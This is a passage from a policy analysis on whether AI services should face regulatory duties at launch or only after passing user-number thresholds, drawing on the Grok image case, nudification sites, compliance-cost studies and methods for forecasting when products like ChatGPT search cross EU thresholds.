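| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK regulator, contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image creation to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
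| Mid-January | X says it will no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 14 October | Ofcom moves to deciding whether X met its duties |

The Ofcom dates come from RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

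Conger and colleagues found that the January limits significantly reduced the number of images. X imposed them while it faced Ofcom's deadline, protests from victims and several governments' inquiries, so the evidence does not show which pressure mattered most. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still generate sexual images in private. Ofcom's case does not cover xAI, which Ofcom found to be outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*.

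The most important EU duty applied before any of this, when X had to send the Commission a risk assessment before launching any Grok feature with a critical effect. The Commission is investigating whether it did, among other questions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X's published reports suggest it did not take the risk seriously. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X has produced assessed Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so the later reports should have covered it.

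If X skipped the assessment, the case is little evidence of what the duty achieves when a company complies. It does show that a company can have the duty for more than two years and still release a feature like this one. An earlier trigger would have made no difference, because X was already over the threshold and the duties had started, but better enforcement might have. The Commission could have asked why the annual reports did not mention a chatbot that anyone on X could see, and demanded an assessment before the image feature spread. Nobody had to predict a new kind of harm, because websites had offered fake nudes for years.

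Even a risk assessment might not have helped. According to Vergnolle, X's reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X reached that conclusion about its whole platform and could easily have reached it about Grok too. Grok's safety team also reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025. A duty to assess risk makes a product safer only if someone outside the company challenges weak assessments.

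The Commission has been slow to do that. On 3 December 2026, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024, it provisionally found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the finding. The same day, Vergnolle described the Grok investigation as unfinished after ten months and asked whether Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced its existing ones.

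### A ban that applies at any size

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited anyone from selling, providing or using an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies from launch, whatever the product's size. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) explains that it covers general chatbots as well as dedicated nudification tools, but exempts generators with adequate technical safeguards. Someone who strips the safeguards from a freely available model becomes responsible for the altered version. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

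If the ban had applied a year earlier, regulators would have had a simpler case against Grok. They would have had to show that Grok could produce the images and that its safeguards were inadequate, without arguing about systemic risk or which services belong in X's report. A large company with a business in the EU also has a strong reason to avoid such a fine, so xAI might plausibly have restricted the feature before launch. But the DSA's fines of up to 6% of turnover gave it a similar reason, and they did not prevent the surge.

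A size threshold fails most clearly for small websites. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) and his co-author Benjamin Shultz looked at the ten most-visited nudification sites, which together had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026. Even if every visit had come from a different person, the total would be about a seventh of the DSA's threshold for a single service. The number of users is also a poor measure of the number of victims, since one user can upload photographs of a whole school class.

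On the first day of the EU's ban on AI "nudification", nine of the ten sites that Mantzarlis and Shultz tested were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Mantzarlis and Shultz tested the sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The main safeguard appeared to be a box in which users state that they have the person's consent. Because the person in the picture did not exist, the test cannot show whether the sites would have detected that consent was missing.

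One day is too short to judge a ban, but the arrangements for enforcing this one were incomplete. National authorities have to enforce most of it, and Austria had not yet named one, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens, who campaigned for the ban. The Commission's guidelines on applying it are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Small, often offshore sites are hard to reach directly, so regulators may do better to go through the large companies that lead people to them. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It could do so because all four are in the DSA's strictest tier, so in this case a size threshold helps against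 tools far too small to meet it.

That approach leaves out companies that are not large platforms. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, proposed requiring app stores, payment providers, website hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexualized deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. Many of the others appeared on pages that advertised nudification tools beside their name or portrait, or in search results for material that a site had since removed.

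Regulators will also need a lawful way to test the tools. A convincing test requires a real person's photograph, and uploading one without consent would cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that authorities either get full access to how the sites process uploads or use photographs that volunteers have donated.

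## Reasons to wait until a product has users

Much of the cost of a risk assessment or an outside audit is fixed, so a company pays almost as much for a product with 500 users as for one with 500,000. Supporters of scale triggers therefore oppose imposing such duties at launch, even if they accept that some harms come early. They argue that launch duties burden new firms, waste effort on products that stay small, are based on guesses about risk, and sometimes give auditors and researchers nothing to examine.

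### Fixed costs and new firms

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants legal duties to apply to AI companies only after they succeed in the market. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025) that compliance work diverts a start-up's money from its product, making the market more concentrated and leaving consumers with fewer choices. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it would gain from the exemption they propose.

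They prefer rules triggered by revenue to rules triggered by inputs because a very small company can train an expensive model. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation between the two, Appenzeller describes a typical start-up as seven people around a table, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. Writing an impact report would slow them down a lot. Some of the firm's start-ups spent $100 million on training within their first year.

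Appenzeller and Perault also doubt that anyone can calculate the inputs when developers build on each other's models. They cite a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training an open Meta model on examples of reasoning. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 and that all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. A law can settle this by stating what counts, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for deciding that. California's SB 53 already excludes companies that lightly adapt someone else's model.

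Independent evidence on the burden comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Since May 2018 it has applied to firms of any size that handle EU residents' personal data, so it works much like a rule that applies from launch. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared the cloud computing records of EU and US firms. The researchers estimated that the law raised the cost of using data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. Their estimate doesn't include any effect on innovation.

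New products suffered much more, according to *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of available apps left when the law took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by 47%. In the paper's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. The law covered the whole market, so there were no unaffected apps for comparison. But entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a policy change at Google is an unlikely cause. The two studies are compatible, because a small cost for an established firm can exceed everything a small app earns.

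The evidence that such costs entrench large firms is weaker. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers and the market was 17% more concentrated, mainly in favor of Google and Facebook. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which was still about 6% more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so stricter enforcement might have had a more lasting effect.

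Compliance costs are probably a minor cause of concentration in the market for the most advanced AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes that concentration to high barriers to entry, including development costs that could reach hundreds of millions of dollars per model. The argument about compliance costs is more persuasive for small companies that build apps on other companies' models.

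Estimates of what AI rules cost a small company vary enormously:

- California's official estimate for a privacy risk assessment is about $6,800 in the first year, according to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*. Rinehart thinks it is too low, because small firms often have to hire consultants, and calculates $17,760 at market rates.
- The state's estimate for its rules on automated decisions is $21,874 to $32,810.
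- A new quality management system, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk uses such as grading students, costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. These figures come from CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the think tank that helped to prepare the cost study for the European Commission.

CEPS published its clarification because a lobbying dispute had distorted another of its figures. It had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system, but only if the maker met none of the requirements already. It assumed that about a tenth of AI systems were high-risk. In January 2026, Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* still gave roughly 17% as the overhead on AI systems in general. The EU's own test found that the Act would not affect most small firms, according to *AI Act*,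 from Ireland's Department of Enterprise.

Exempting small firms makes it easier to start a business but harder to expand one, and some companies deliberately stay just below a threshold, according to *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses* (Trebbi, Simkovic and Zhang, 2024). In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured the share of wages that US employers spend on compliance work. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the GDPR studies, still favors reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, because uniform duties burden small ones most.

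### Small firms with many users, and late revenue

Wikipedia serves a huge audience with a small staff, and some firms with few employees are not short of money either. Appenzeller cites a company that reached annualized revenue of $500 million after about 15 months with only tens of employees. Perault sees it as a drawback that SB 53 could put this company in the same tier as Google, but he accepts as fair the reply that such a company can afford a general counsel. The cost argument depends on a firm lacking resources, so it does not apply to this company.

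A company with many users and little revenue can be slow to reach a revenue threshold. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users pay $20 a month and the rest pay nothing. The company then earns $12 per user per year and needs about 42 million users to reach SB 53's threshold of $500 million. If only 1% pay, it needs about 208 million. Appenzeller and Perault also discuss a Texas proposal for a threshold of $100 billion, which they think would still separate start-ups from larger companies. At $12 per user, a chatbot would need 8.3 billion users to reach it, roughly the world's population. Advertising and sales to businesses would reduce the number of users needed, but the revenue would still come long after the users.

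Supporters of waiting can answer that a threshold based on users instead of revenue removes the problem, at least for harms that grow with use. They can keep the rest of their case. A free service with tens of millions of users can usually raise money from investors to pay for compliance.

### A thousand launches

Most products never become large, so duties that apply at launch make companies spend effort on many products that would have harmed few people. Suppose that companies launch 1,000 products and five eventually reach the size threshold. Companies would have to pay for compliance on all 1,000 products under a launch duty, but on only five if the duty applied once a product was large. The launch duty would, however, prevent some harm from those five products before the later duty took effect.

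If the duty costs *c* per product and prevents harm worth *H* in each successful one, starting at launch is worthwhile when

5 × *H* > 995 × *c*, or *H* > 199 × *c*

The table uses California's estimate for a risk assessment, its upper estimate for automated-decision rules, and CEPS's upper estimate for a quality system with a year's maintenance. For simplicity, it counts one euro as one dollar. The last three columns show the net benefit of starting at launch for different values of *H*.

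| Cost per product | Extra cost of a launch duty | *H* = $1 million | *H* = $10 million | *H* = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | $7 million | –$2 million | +$43 million | +$493 million |
| $33,000 | $33 million | –$28 million | +$17 million | +$467 million |
| $400,000 | $398 million | –$393 million | –$348 million | +$102 million |

The cheapest duty breaks even if it prevents about $1.4 million of harm per successful product, or 3 cents for each of 45 million users. The most expensive duty has to prevent about $80 million, or $1.77 per user. The argument for waiting is therefore strong only when the launch duty is expensive.

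Five successes in 1,000 is a generous assumption. In Janßen and colleagues' data, about 7% of the apps in an average quarterly cohort had reached 100,000 installations, and the EU's threshold is 450 times that number. If only one product in 1,000 succeeds, the harm prevented in that product has to exceed 999 times the cost per product, or about $7 million for the cheapest duty.

The example also assumes that the other 995 products do no harm, which is doubtful given the cases of Character.AI and the nudification sites. A duty that prevents more harm in an ordinary small product than it costs is worth imposing at launch, even if no product ever becomes large.

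The example leaves out products that companies never launch because of the duty. The apps that left after the GDPR had few users, so their loss mattered little. But the number of new apps that later reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law deterred future successes along with failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate a long-run loss of 32% in consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay. They do not put a value on the privacy gained. Apps did become less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend. If an AI launch duty deterred new products on this scale, the loss could far exceed the compliance bills in the table.

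### What regulators learn from use

The third argument starts from Collingridge's observation that people know least about a technology while it is still easy to change. Appenzeller argues that once a model has a use in the market, everyone understands how it ought to behave, whereas regulating researchers while they train it is much harder. He and Perault cite an early proposal that became outdated. In 2023, the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two years later, almost every commercial model was larger than that.

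The EU has had a similar difficulty with the AI Act's high-risk duties, which depend on how people use a system, not on its size. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them because the technical standards and guidance companies needed were not ready, and warned that going ahead could significantly raise compliance costs. EU legislators agreed and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

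Regulators learn from a product's use only if someone records what happens and tells them, as OpenAI had to do with its EU user numbers. The need to learn from use is a good reason to delay detailed rules, but it is also a reason to require the makers of small products to count their users and report serious incidents.

Waiting also teaches little about hazards that are already familiar. Appenzeller says that nearly every image-generation site filters out child sexual abuse material, because the law on it is clear. Grok's images, and the nudification sites that accepted every test picture, show that some companies filter badly or not at all. Appenzeller also doubts that a model could help design a biological weapon, because he thinks models only repeat what is already on the internet. That reasoning no longer holds, since AI models have now solved mathematical problems that had been open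 for decades. If a single user could cause the harm, learning from use may come too late.

The usual objection to waiting is that a product is hardest to change once people depend on it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that when switching AI suppliers is expensive, business customers who discover a fault have little power to make the supplier fix it. Supporters of waiting can reply that an online service is much easier to change than a car or a power station. OpenAI restored the previous version of ChatGPT's model in about a day, and X restricted Grok's images within about two weeks.

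That reply works when a company wants to fix a fault, but it is less convincing when users are attached to the feature or the company earns money from it. Character.AI took more than three years to bar minors from open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators who wait should therefore expect a company's business model to be hard to change, even though its AI's answers are easy to correct.

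### Duties with little to examine

Some duties work only when a product has many users. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. With 10,000 users, there is a 90% chance that it has harmed nobody, so an auditor would probably find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the product is safe. The chance of at least one case reaches 95% only at about 300,000 users. With 45 million users, there would be about 450 cases, enough for researchers to look for patterns. Researchers also have little to study on whether a chatbot shifts public opinion until a sizable part of the public uses it.

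This is a good argument for a threshold, but 45 million is 150 times as many users as 300,000. Researchers could have studied harms of this frequency long before ChatGPT search reached the EU's strictest tier. Cost is the better reason for a high threshold. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi estimate that total compliance costs a large platform at least $150 million a year, which no company with 300,000 users could pay. Giving researchers access to existing data should cost much less than a full audit, so there is little reason for the two duties to start at the same size.

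### Which duties can wait

The case for waiting applies to independent audits, yearly assessments of effects on elections and public debate, and most researcher access to data, because these are expensive or need many users. It does not apply to bans on particular outputs, a procedure for users who write about suicide, or the publication of user numbers, because these cost little or deal with known hazards. Perault himself says that small companies should obey consumer protection law and other existing laws when they use AI.

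The argument for waiting until a product has users also does not apply to safety tests before the release of a very powerful model. These tests usually cost little compared with training, and such a model can be dangerous even with few users. Andreessen Horowitz disagrees, because it opposes regulating how companies develop models.

The choice between requiring a rule at launch and waiting is least clear for risk assessments. If an assessment costs about $7,000, it would be worth requiring before launch for most consumer chatbots, provided it prevents at least a few cents of harm per user in the products that succeed. If it costs $400,000, requiring it before launch makes sense only where a small product could do serious harm.

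## Metrics that could warn before the threshold is reached

Applying rules only once a product is large is easier to defend if regulators can tell when it is about to become large. They could then prepare their decision, and the company could prepare its first risk assessment, before the product passes the threshold. An early-warning metric is a measurement, taken before a product reaches the threshold, that predicts whether and when it will pass it.

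A useful metric has to be timely. Use of ChatGPT's search function was doubling about every 80 days in early 2025, so a figure three months old was less than half the current one. The metric also has to be hard to game, because a company has a reason to look small if it wants to avoid duties and big if it wants investors. It has to cover the right territory, since a worldwide total is a poor guide to the number of users in the EU. It also has to track use instead of attention, because a product can be in the news for weeks without many people returning to it.

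### Six candidates

| Metric | Who has the exact figure | What outsiders can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate or doubling time | Whoever has the underlying count | A calculation from any two published counts | Very unstable while a product is small |
| App downloads | The app stores and the developer | Estimates from analytics firms within weeks | Includes people who never return |
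| Web traffic | The website's owner | Estimates from analytics firms within weeks | Counts visits, and misses use through apps |
| Sign-ups | The company | Whatever the company announces | Never falls, and may include bots |
| Customers of a model's programming interface | The company that hosts the model | Whatever the company announces | One customer may have millions of users |
| Installed base for a new feature | The company that owns the host product | Often a published user count | Gives only an upper limit |

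A growth rate is only as reliable as the user counts behind it, and it can mislead badly when a product is new. If an app goes from 1,000 to 8,000 users in a month, it is doubling every ten days and would have 45 million users about four months later at that rate. Almost no app keeps growing that fast, so a regulator that watches growth rates also needs a minimum size below which it ignores them.

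Download and traffic estimates are the best public measures because analytics firms can break them down by country and update them quickly. Figures for EU visits to nudification sites in October 2026, for example, were public by the start of December. But neither detects a new feature in an app people have already installed, or a model that reaches them through another company's product.

A company can count sign-ups immediately, but some services don't require an account. A company that sells access to its model through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, knows how many customers it has but usually not how many people use those customers' apps.

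The installed base is the only one of the six metrics that a company can know before release. If a company plans to add an AI feature to a product with 60 million users in the EU, up to 60 million people may soon have the feature. The company can be less sure how many will use it, but the number can be large. For example, Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, the UK regulator's list of services with extra duties, includes Feed Deep Dive, an AI search assistant inside Facebook, in a category for search engines with more than 7 million monthly users in the UK. Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT's search function are in the same category.

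### Monthly reports for each model

Röttger and colleagues, in their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, give the most detailed plan for collecting figures on use. They define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, by giving it input and getting a response. Reading an article that a model wrote doesn't count, nor does having a spam filter sort one's email. If these indirect uses counted, nearly everyone online would be within reach of every major model.

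The duty to report would fall on providers, meaning whoever makes a model available to users. A provider could be the model's developer, a cloud company that hosts someone else's model, a start-up with a chatbot built on a model, or an employer that runs a model for its staff. People who run a model only for themselves would not have to report.

Each month, a provider would first count the users who sent more than a set number of requests to any of its general-purpose models. If the count was below a reporting threshold, the provider would file nothing. Röttger and colleagues expect the threshold to be in the thousands of users and hundreds of providers to have to report. They prefer counting users to measuring staff or revenue because a small company can serve many people. Once above the threshold, a provider would keep reporting until it could show that it had dropped below.

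The report itself would be a simple spreadsheet, filed every month, with a row for each model and three numbers in each row:

- registered users of the provider's own apps and websites
- unique internet addresses, for people who use those apps and websites without an account
- customers who use the model through the API

All three would count only people who sent more than a set number of requests. Röttger and colleagues want that number to be higher than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. The DSA's user count includes people who use a service only once in a month.

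The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. If a model reached people through fifty companies' apps, the developer would report fifty API customers, each app maker would report its own 2 million users, and the total would come to about 100 million. Someone who used two of the apps would be counted twice. The study treats double counting as negligible, which is doubtful for a model in dozens of popular apps, but this error matters much less for a warning than for a legal finding.

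Nobody can yet say where the thresholds should be, because nobody knows how many providers there are or how many people use each model. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that reporting start several months before the regulator sets exact thresholds and any further obligations begin. The regulator could then use the reported data to set a reporting threshold that covers, say, 90% of all users or the 100 largest providers. It could set the separate threshold at which reach counts as a sign of systemic risk somewhere in the millions of users, so that only the most widely used models pass it.

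They think this would take companies little effort, since most already track these numbers, and that monthly reports would be frequent enough. They leave open whether regulators can demand the reports under the EU's AI Act. Without a legal duty, the companies with the most to lose could decline to report.

Counting each model's users separately also causes problems when a company updates its product. A new default model in ChatGPT could have hundreds of millions of users before the first monthly report is due, so no growth rate would give any warning. The regulator would have to track the product as well as the model, or ask companies which releases they plan and how many people already use each product involved.

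### Public data and surveys as a warning

Röttger and colleagues considered replacing companies' reports with public data, such as downloads from Hugging Face (a site that hosts open models), stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, search volume, news coverage, academic citations and mentions on social media. They rejected all of these because none measures how many people use a particular model in a particular month, and none can be limited to the EU. The Hugging Face and GitHub figures also don't exist for closed models, and anyone can inflate the number of forum posts or social media mentions.

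These are good reasons not to impose legal duties based on public data. Larger errors are acceptable in a warning, because its first consequence can be as small as a letter requesting the company's real numbers. The study also calls for a metric that shows when a model falls back below the threshold, which is essential for ending a duty but unnecessary for a warning.

When growth is fast, errors in outside estimates of user numbers have less effect on the forecast date for reaching the threshold. If an estimate is twice the true number, the forecast date is one doubling time too early. For ChatGPT search in spring 2025, that was less than three months. For a product that doubles once a year, it is a year, but the regulator also has much more time to check.

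The objections about closed models and gaming still apply to most of the measures on the study's list. But the list omits web traffic and app downloads, and analysts have used web traffic to estimate ChatGPT's users since its first months. Ofcom already combines public and private sources. Its *FAQs* (2026) say it demanded information from companies and used its own research and third-party data to decide which services belonged on its register.

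The study's main objection to surveys is that people don't know which version of a model they are using. That rules out surveys for the AI Act, which regulates models. It doesn't rule them out for the DSA, which regulates services, because most people who use ChatGPT know that they do. The study's other objection is that a regulator would need large, representative surveys in every member state about once a month, which would be expensive.

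A much smaller survey would be enough for a warning. Suppose that 9 million people, or 2% of the EU's population, use a product. A random sample of 2,000 people would put its share between about 1.4% and 2.6%, which is accurate enough to distinguish it from a product near the 10% threshold, but not to measure growth from one month to the next. Public data and surveys are therefore good for deciding which companies to ask for their own counts, which are better for forecasting when a product will pass the threshold.

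### Forecasting the date

If a product keeps growing at a constant exponential rate, the time it needs to reach a threshold is

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current users)

where log2 is the number of doublings needed to get from the current figure to the threshold. A product with 11.25 million users needs two doublings to reach 45 million. If it doubles every three months, it will get there in six.

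OpenAI's first two figures for ChatGPT search in the EU were both public by the end of April 2025. Goodwin, in *ChatGPT search has 41 million average monthly users in EU*, reported the rise from 11.2 million to 41.3 million at the time and noted that the service was approaching the DSA threshold. The periods behind the two averages ended 151 days apart, on 31 October 2024 and 31 March 2025. The calculation has two steps:

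doubling time = 151 ÷ log2(41.3 ÷ 11.2) = 151 ÷ 1.88 ≈ 80 days

time to threshold = 80 × log2(45 ÷ 41.3) = 80 × 0.124 ≈ 10 days

The forecast crossing is therefore 10 April 2025. The service probably crossed around 15 April, so the forecast was only a few days off.

If the Commission had designated the service on 10 April 2025, its four-month grace period would have ended on 10 August 2025, when the service had roughly 89 million users. The actual deadline is January 2027, almost 17 months later. For the duties to start on the day the service crossed the threshold, the four months would have had to begin around 10 December 2024, when its average, again assuming steady growth, was only about 16 million users.

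Nobody outside OpenAI could have made that forecast in December 2024, because calculating a doubling time requires two figures and the DSA's six-month averages are published too rarely. By the time both figures were public, at the end of April 2025, the forecast date had already passed. If growth was steady, the monthly count was about 33 million in December 2024 and rising by about 30% a month. An official who had the monthly counts for October, November and December could have forecast the April crossing in early January, about three months ahead.

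The April forecast was also easy, because the service was already at 92% of the threshold. The rule is less accurate when the service has further to grow. The table uses the same two figures to forecast when the service would pass higher levels, and compares these forecasts with estimates from the later averages, including the 159.1 million that PPC Land reported.

| Line | Forecast from the first two figures | Estimated actual date | Error |
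|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 10 April 2025 | 15 April 2025 | 5 days early |
| 100 million | 11 July 2025 | 29 August 2025 | 7 weeks early |
| 150 million | 27 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 6 months early |

Each forecast was too early because growth slowed. An early warning is safer than a late one, but the rule can also warn too late if growth speeds up. ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users doubled from 100 million to 200 million in the nine months to August 2024. At that pace they would have reached 500 million in August 2025, but they reached it by the end of March, about five months sooner. Recalculating the forecast with every new monthly figure limits both kinds of error.

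OpenAI calculates its EU user averages, including the latest of 185.6 million, only to comply with the DSA, and it warns readers not to rely on them for anything else. That includes forecasting, though no better figures are available.

### Advance notice in existing law

The AI Act can require a developer to give notice before its model reaches a threshold. The developer of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the test for systemic risk or after "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Act presumes systemic risk from training compute. The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the test.

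This works because a developer can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, explains that training takes considerable planning, including setting aside the compute in advance.

Developers have been giving the European Commission information since 2025. The Commission reports that its AI Office has used this information in technical discussions with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. So the advance-notice system is operating, but it has been enforced for only a few months.

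The same rule would be harder to apply to user numbers. A company chooses how much compute to use but not how popular its product will be, and it could argue for a long time about when it "knew" that 45 million people would use it. It could hardly deny knowing if its monthly counts were close to the threshold and rising fast, as OpenAI's presumably were in early 2025, or if it were about to release a feature to an installed base larger than the threshold.

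The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission designate a company as a gatekeeper early if it does not yet have an "entrenched and durable position" but foreseeably will in the near future (EUR-Lex, 2022). The Commission can then impose only some of the usual duties, and only those needed to stop the company from gaining that position by unfair means. The duties it can choose from include letting users take their data elsewhere and making operating systems work with rivals' products. The rule therefore protects competition and would do little for a chatbot user in distress.

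The Commission has to investigate first, and it aims to reach provisional findings within six months and a decision within 12. That is slow for a product that doubles in size every few months, but faster than the Act's normal three-year test. Under the three-year test, the duties might not apply to a chatbot launched in January 2026 until November 2029. If the Commission opened an investigation in January 2027 and met its target, the duties could start in July 2028.

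The European Commission has never used this power, according to its April 2026 review of the Act, the *Commission Staff Working Document*. Some of those it consulted said the three-year requirement was too slow for AI services and asked for a shorter period. The Commission replied that the thresholds were right and that it was monitoring possible candidates for early designation.

The Commission has used a forecast in an ordinary designation, though. In April 2024 it designated iPadOS, Apple's operating system for tablets, even though it had too few users to meet the threshold. According to LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025), one reason was that the number of users was close to the threshold and the Commission expected it to rise soon. The Commission also considered how hard it was for users to leave and the advantages Apple gained from scale. In November 2025 it opened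 similar investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, which also fall short of the thresholds.

In the UK, the *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 97* (2023) requires Ofcom to publish a warning list of services that have at least 75% of the users needed for Category 1, the strictest category. The first list, from July 2026, names iMessage, Messenger, Threads and Wikipedia. Being listed brings no extra duties.

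The list gives little warning about fast-growing products because it uses a fixed line of 75% and takes no account of growth. At ChatGPT search's pace in spring 2025, a product would go from that line to the full threshold in about 33 days. Ofcom also lists iMessage, Messenger and Wikipedia on their user numbers alone, and some listed services may never enter Category 1 because they lack the features it requires, such as a system that recommends content. Threads is the only listed service that clearly has the features but too few users, between 5.25 and 7 million.

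ChatGPT's search function could never have appeared on the list, because search engines have their own category and the law requires no warning list for it. The UK handles new products better than the EU in one respect. A service normally has to exceed the threshold on average over at least six months, but for a newer service Ofcom can use the period since launch. Ofcom also says it will keep the user numbers of fast-growing services under review.

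### False alarms

Sora, OpenAI's video app, would have triggered a warning based on downloads. At the pace of its first five days, it would have reached 45 million downloads in about seven and a half months. That forecast would have been badly wrong because interest faded. New downloads in January 2026 were a little over a third of November's.

Waiting for two more months of data would probably have avoided the mistake. But a product that kept growing at ChatGPT search's early 2025 pace would gain about 70% more users during that wait.

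Lowering the warning line gives earlier notice but also more false alarms. How many more depends on how often products of a given size become much larger. Röttger and colleagues expect the number of users per model to follow a power law, with a few models having most of the users, but they don't estimate how steep it is. As an illustration, if half as many products ever reach 20 million users as reach 10 million, and the same holds for every doubling, then the chance that a product at the warning line will reach the threshold equals the line divided by the threshold.

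| Warning line in the EU | Share of alarms that are false | Notice if the product doubles every 80 days | Notice if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million (75%) | 25% | 1 month | 5 months |
| 22.5 million (50%) | 50% | 2.6 months | 12 months |
| 16 million (35%) | 65% | 4 months | 18 months |
| 9 million (20%) | 80% | 6 months | 28 months |
| 4.5 million (10%) | 90% | 9 months | 40 months |

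A warning line would have to be set at about 16 million users to give four months' notice of a product like ChatGPT search, enough to cover the DSA's grace period. On these assumptions, it would produce about two false alarms for every real one, and more if very large products are rarer than the example assumes.

No single user count works as a warning level for both fast- and slow-growing products. If the level were 16 million users, a product that doubles once a year would trigger the warning a year and a half before it reached the threshold. A better rule is to warn when a product is forecast to cross the threshold within six months. The slow product would then trigger the warning at about 32 million users and the fast one at about 9 million. This avoids many needlessly early warnings for slow products, but false alarms remain for fast ones, because forecasts made that far from the threshold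 are least reliable when growth is fastest.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what a warning triggers. If a warning only requires a company to report monthly instead of every six months, even two false alarms for each real one would do little harm. That rate would be much harder to justify if a warning triggered an independent audit.

Existing laws correct false alarms after they occur. The European Commission reports that by April 2026 it had received 15 challenges under the Digital Markets Act from companies that met the thresholds but denied being gatekeepers. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five further. Companies presumably challenge only when they think they can win, so this does not mean that about half of all designations would have been mistakes. In April 2025 the Commission also ended its designation of Facebook Marketplace,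 so the Act's duties no longer apply to it.

A fixed warning line can also become outdated, as the AI Act's compute threshold shows. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months because it reflects the technology of 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A warning line based on users would become outdated too, because 9 million users will become an ordinary size for an AI product as more people use AI every day. A regulator that never moved the line would spend more and more time on products that would never reach 45 million.

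## Duties that phase in automatically

Under designation, a company above the threshold has no new duties until a regulator decides that it does. In ChatGPT's case, that decision was the slowest step, taking the Commission ten of the 20 months. An automatic phase-in puts the schedule in the law, so duties start or grow without a new decision, and the regulator checks afterwards whether the company complied.

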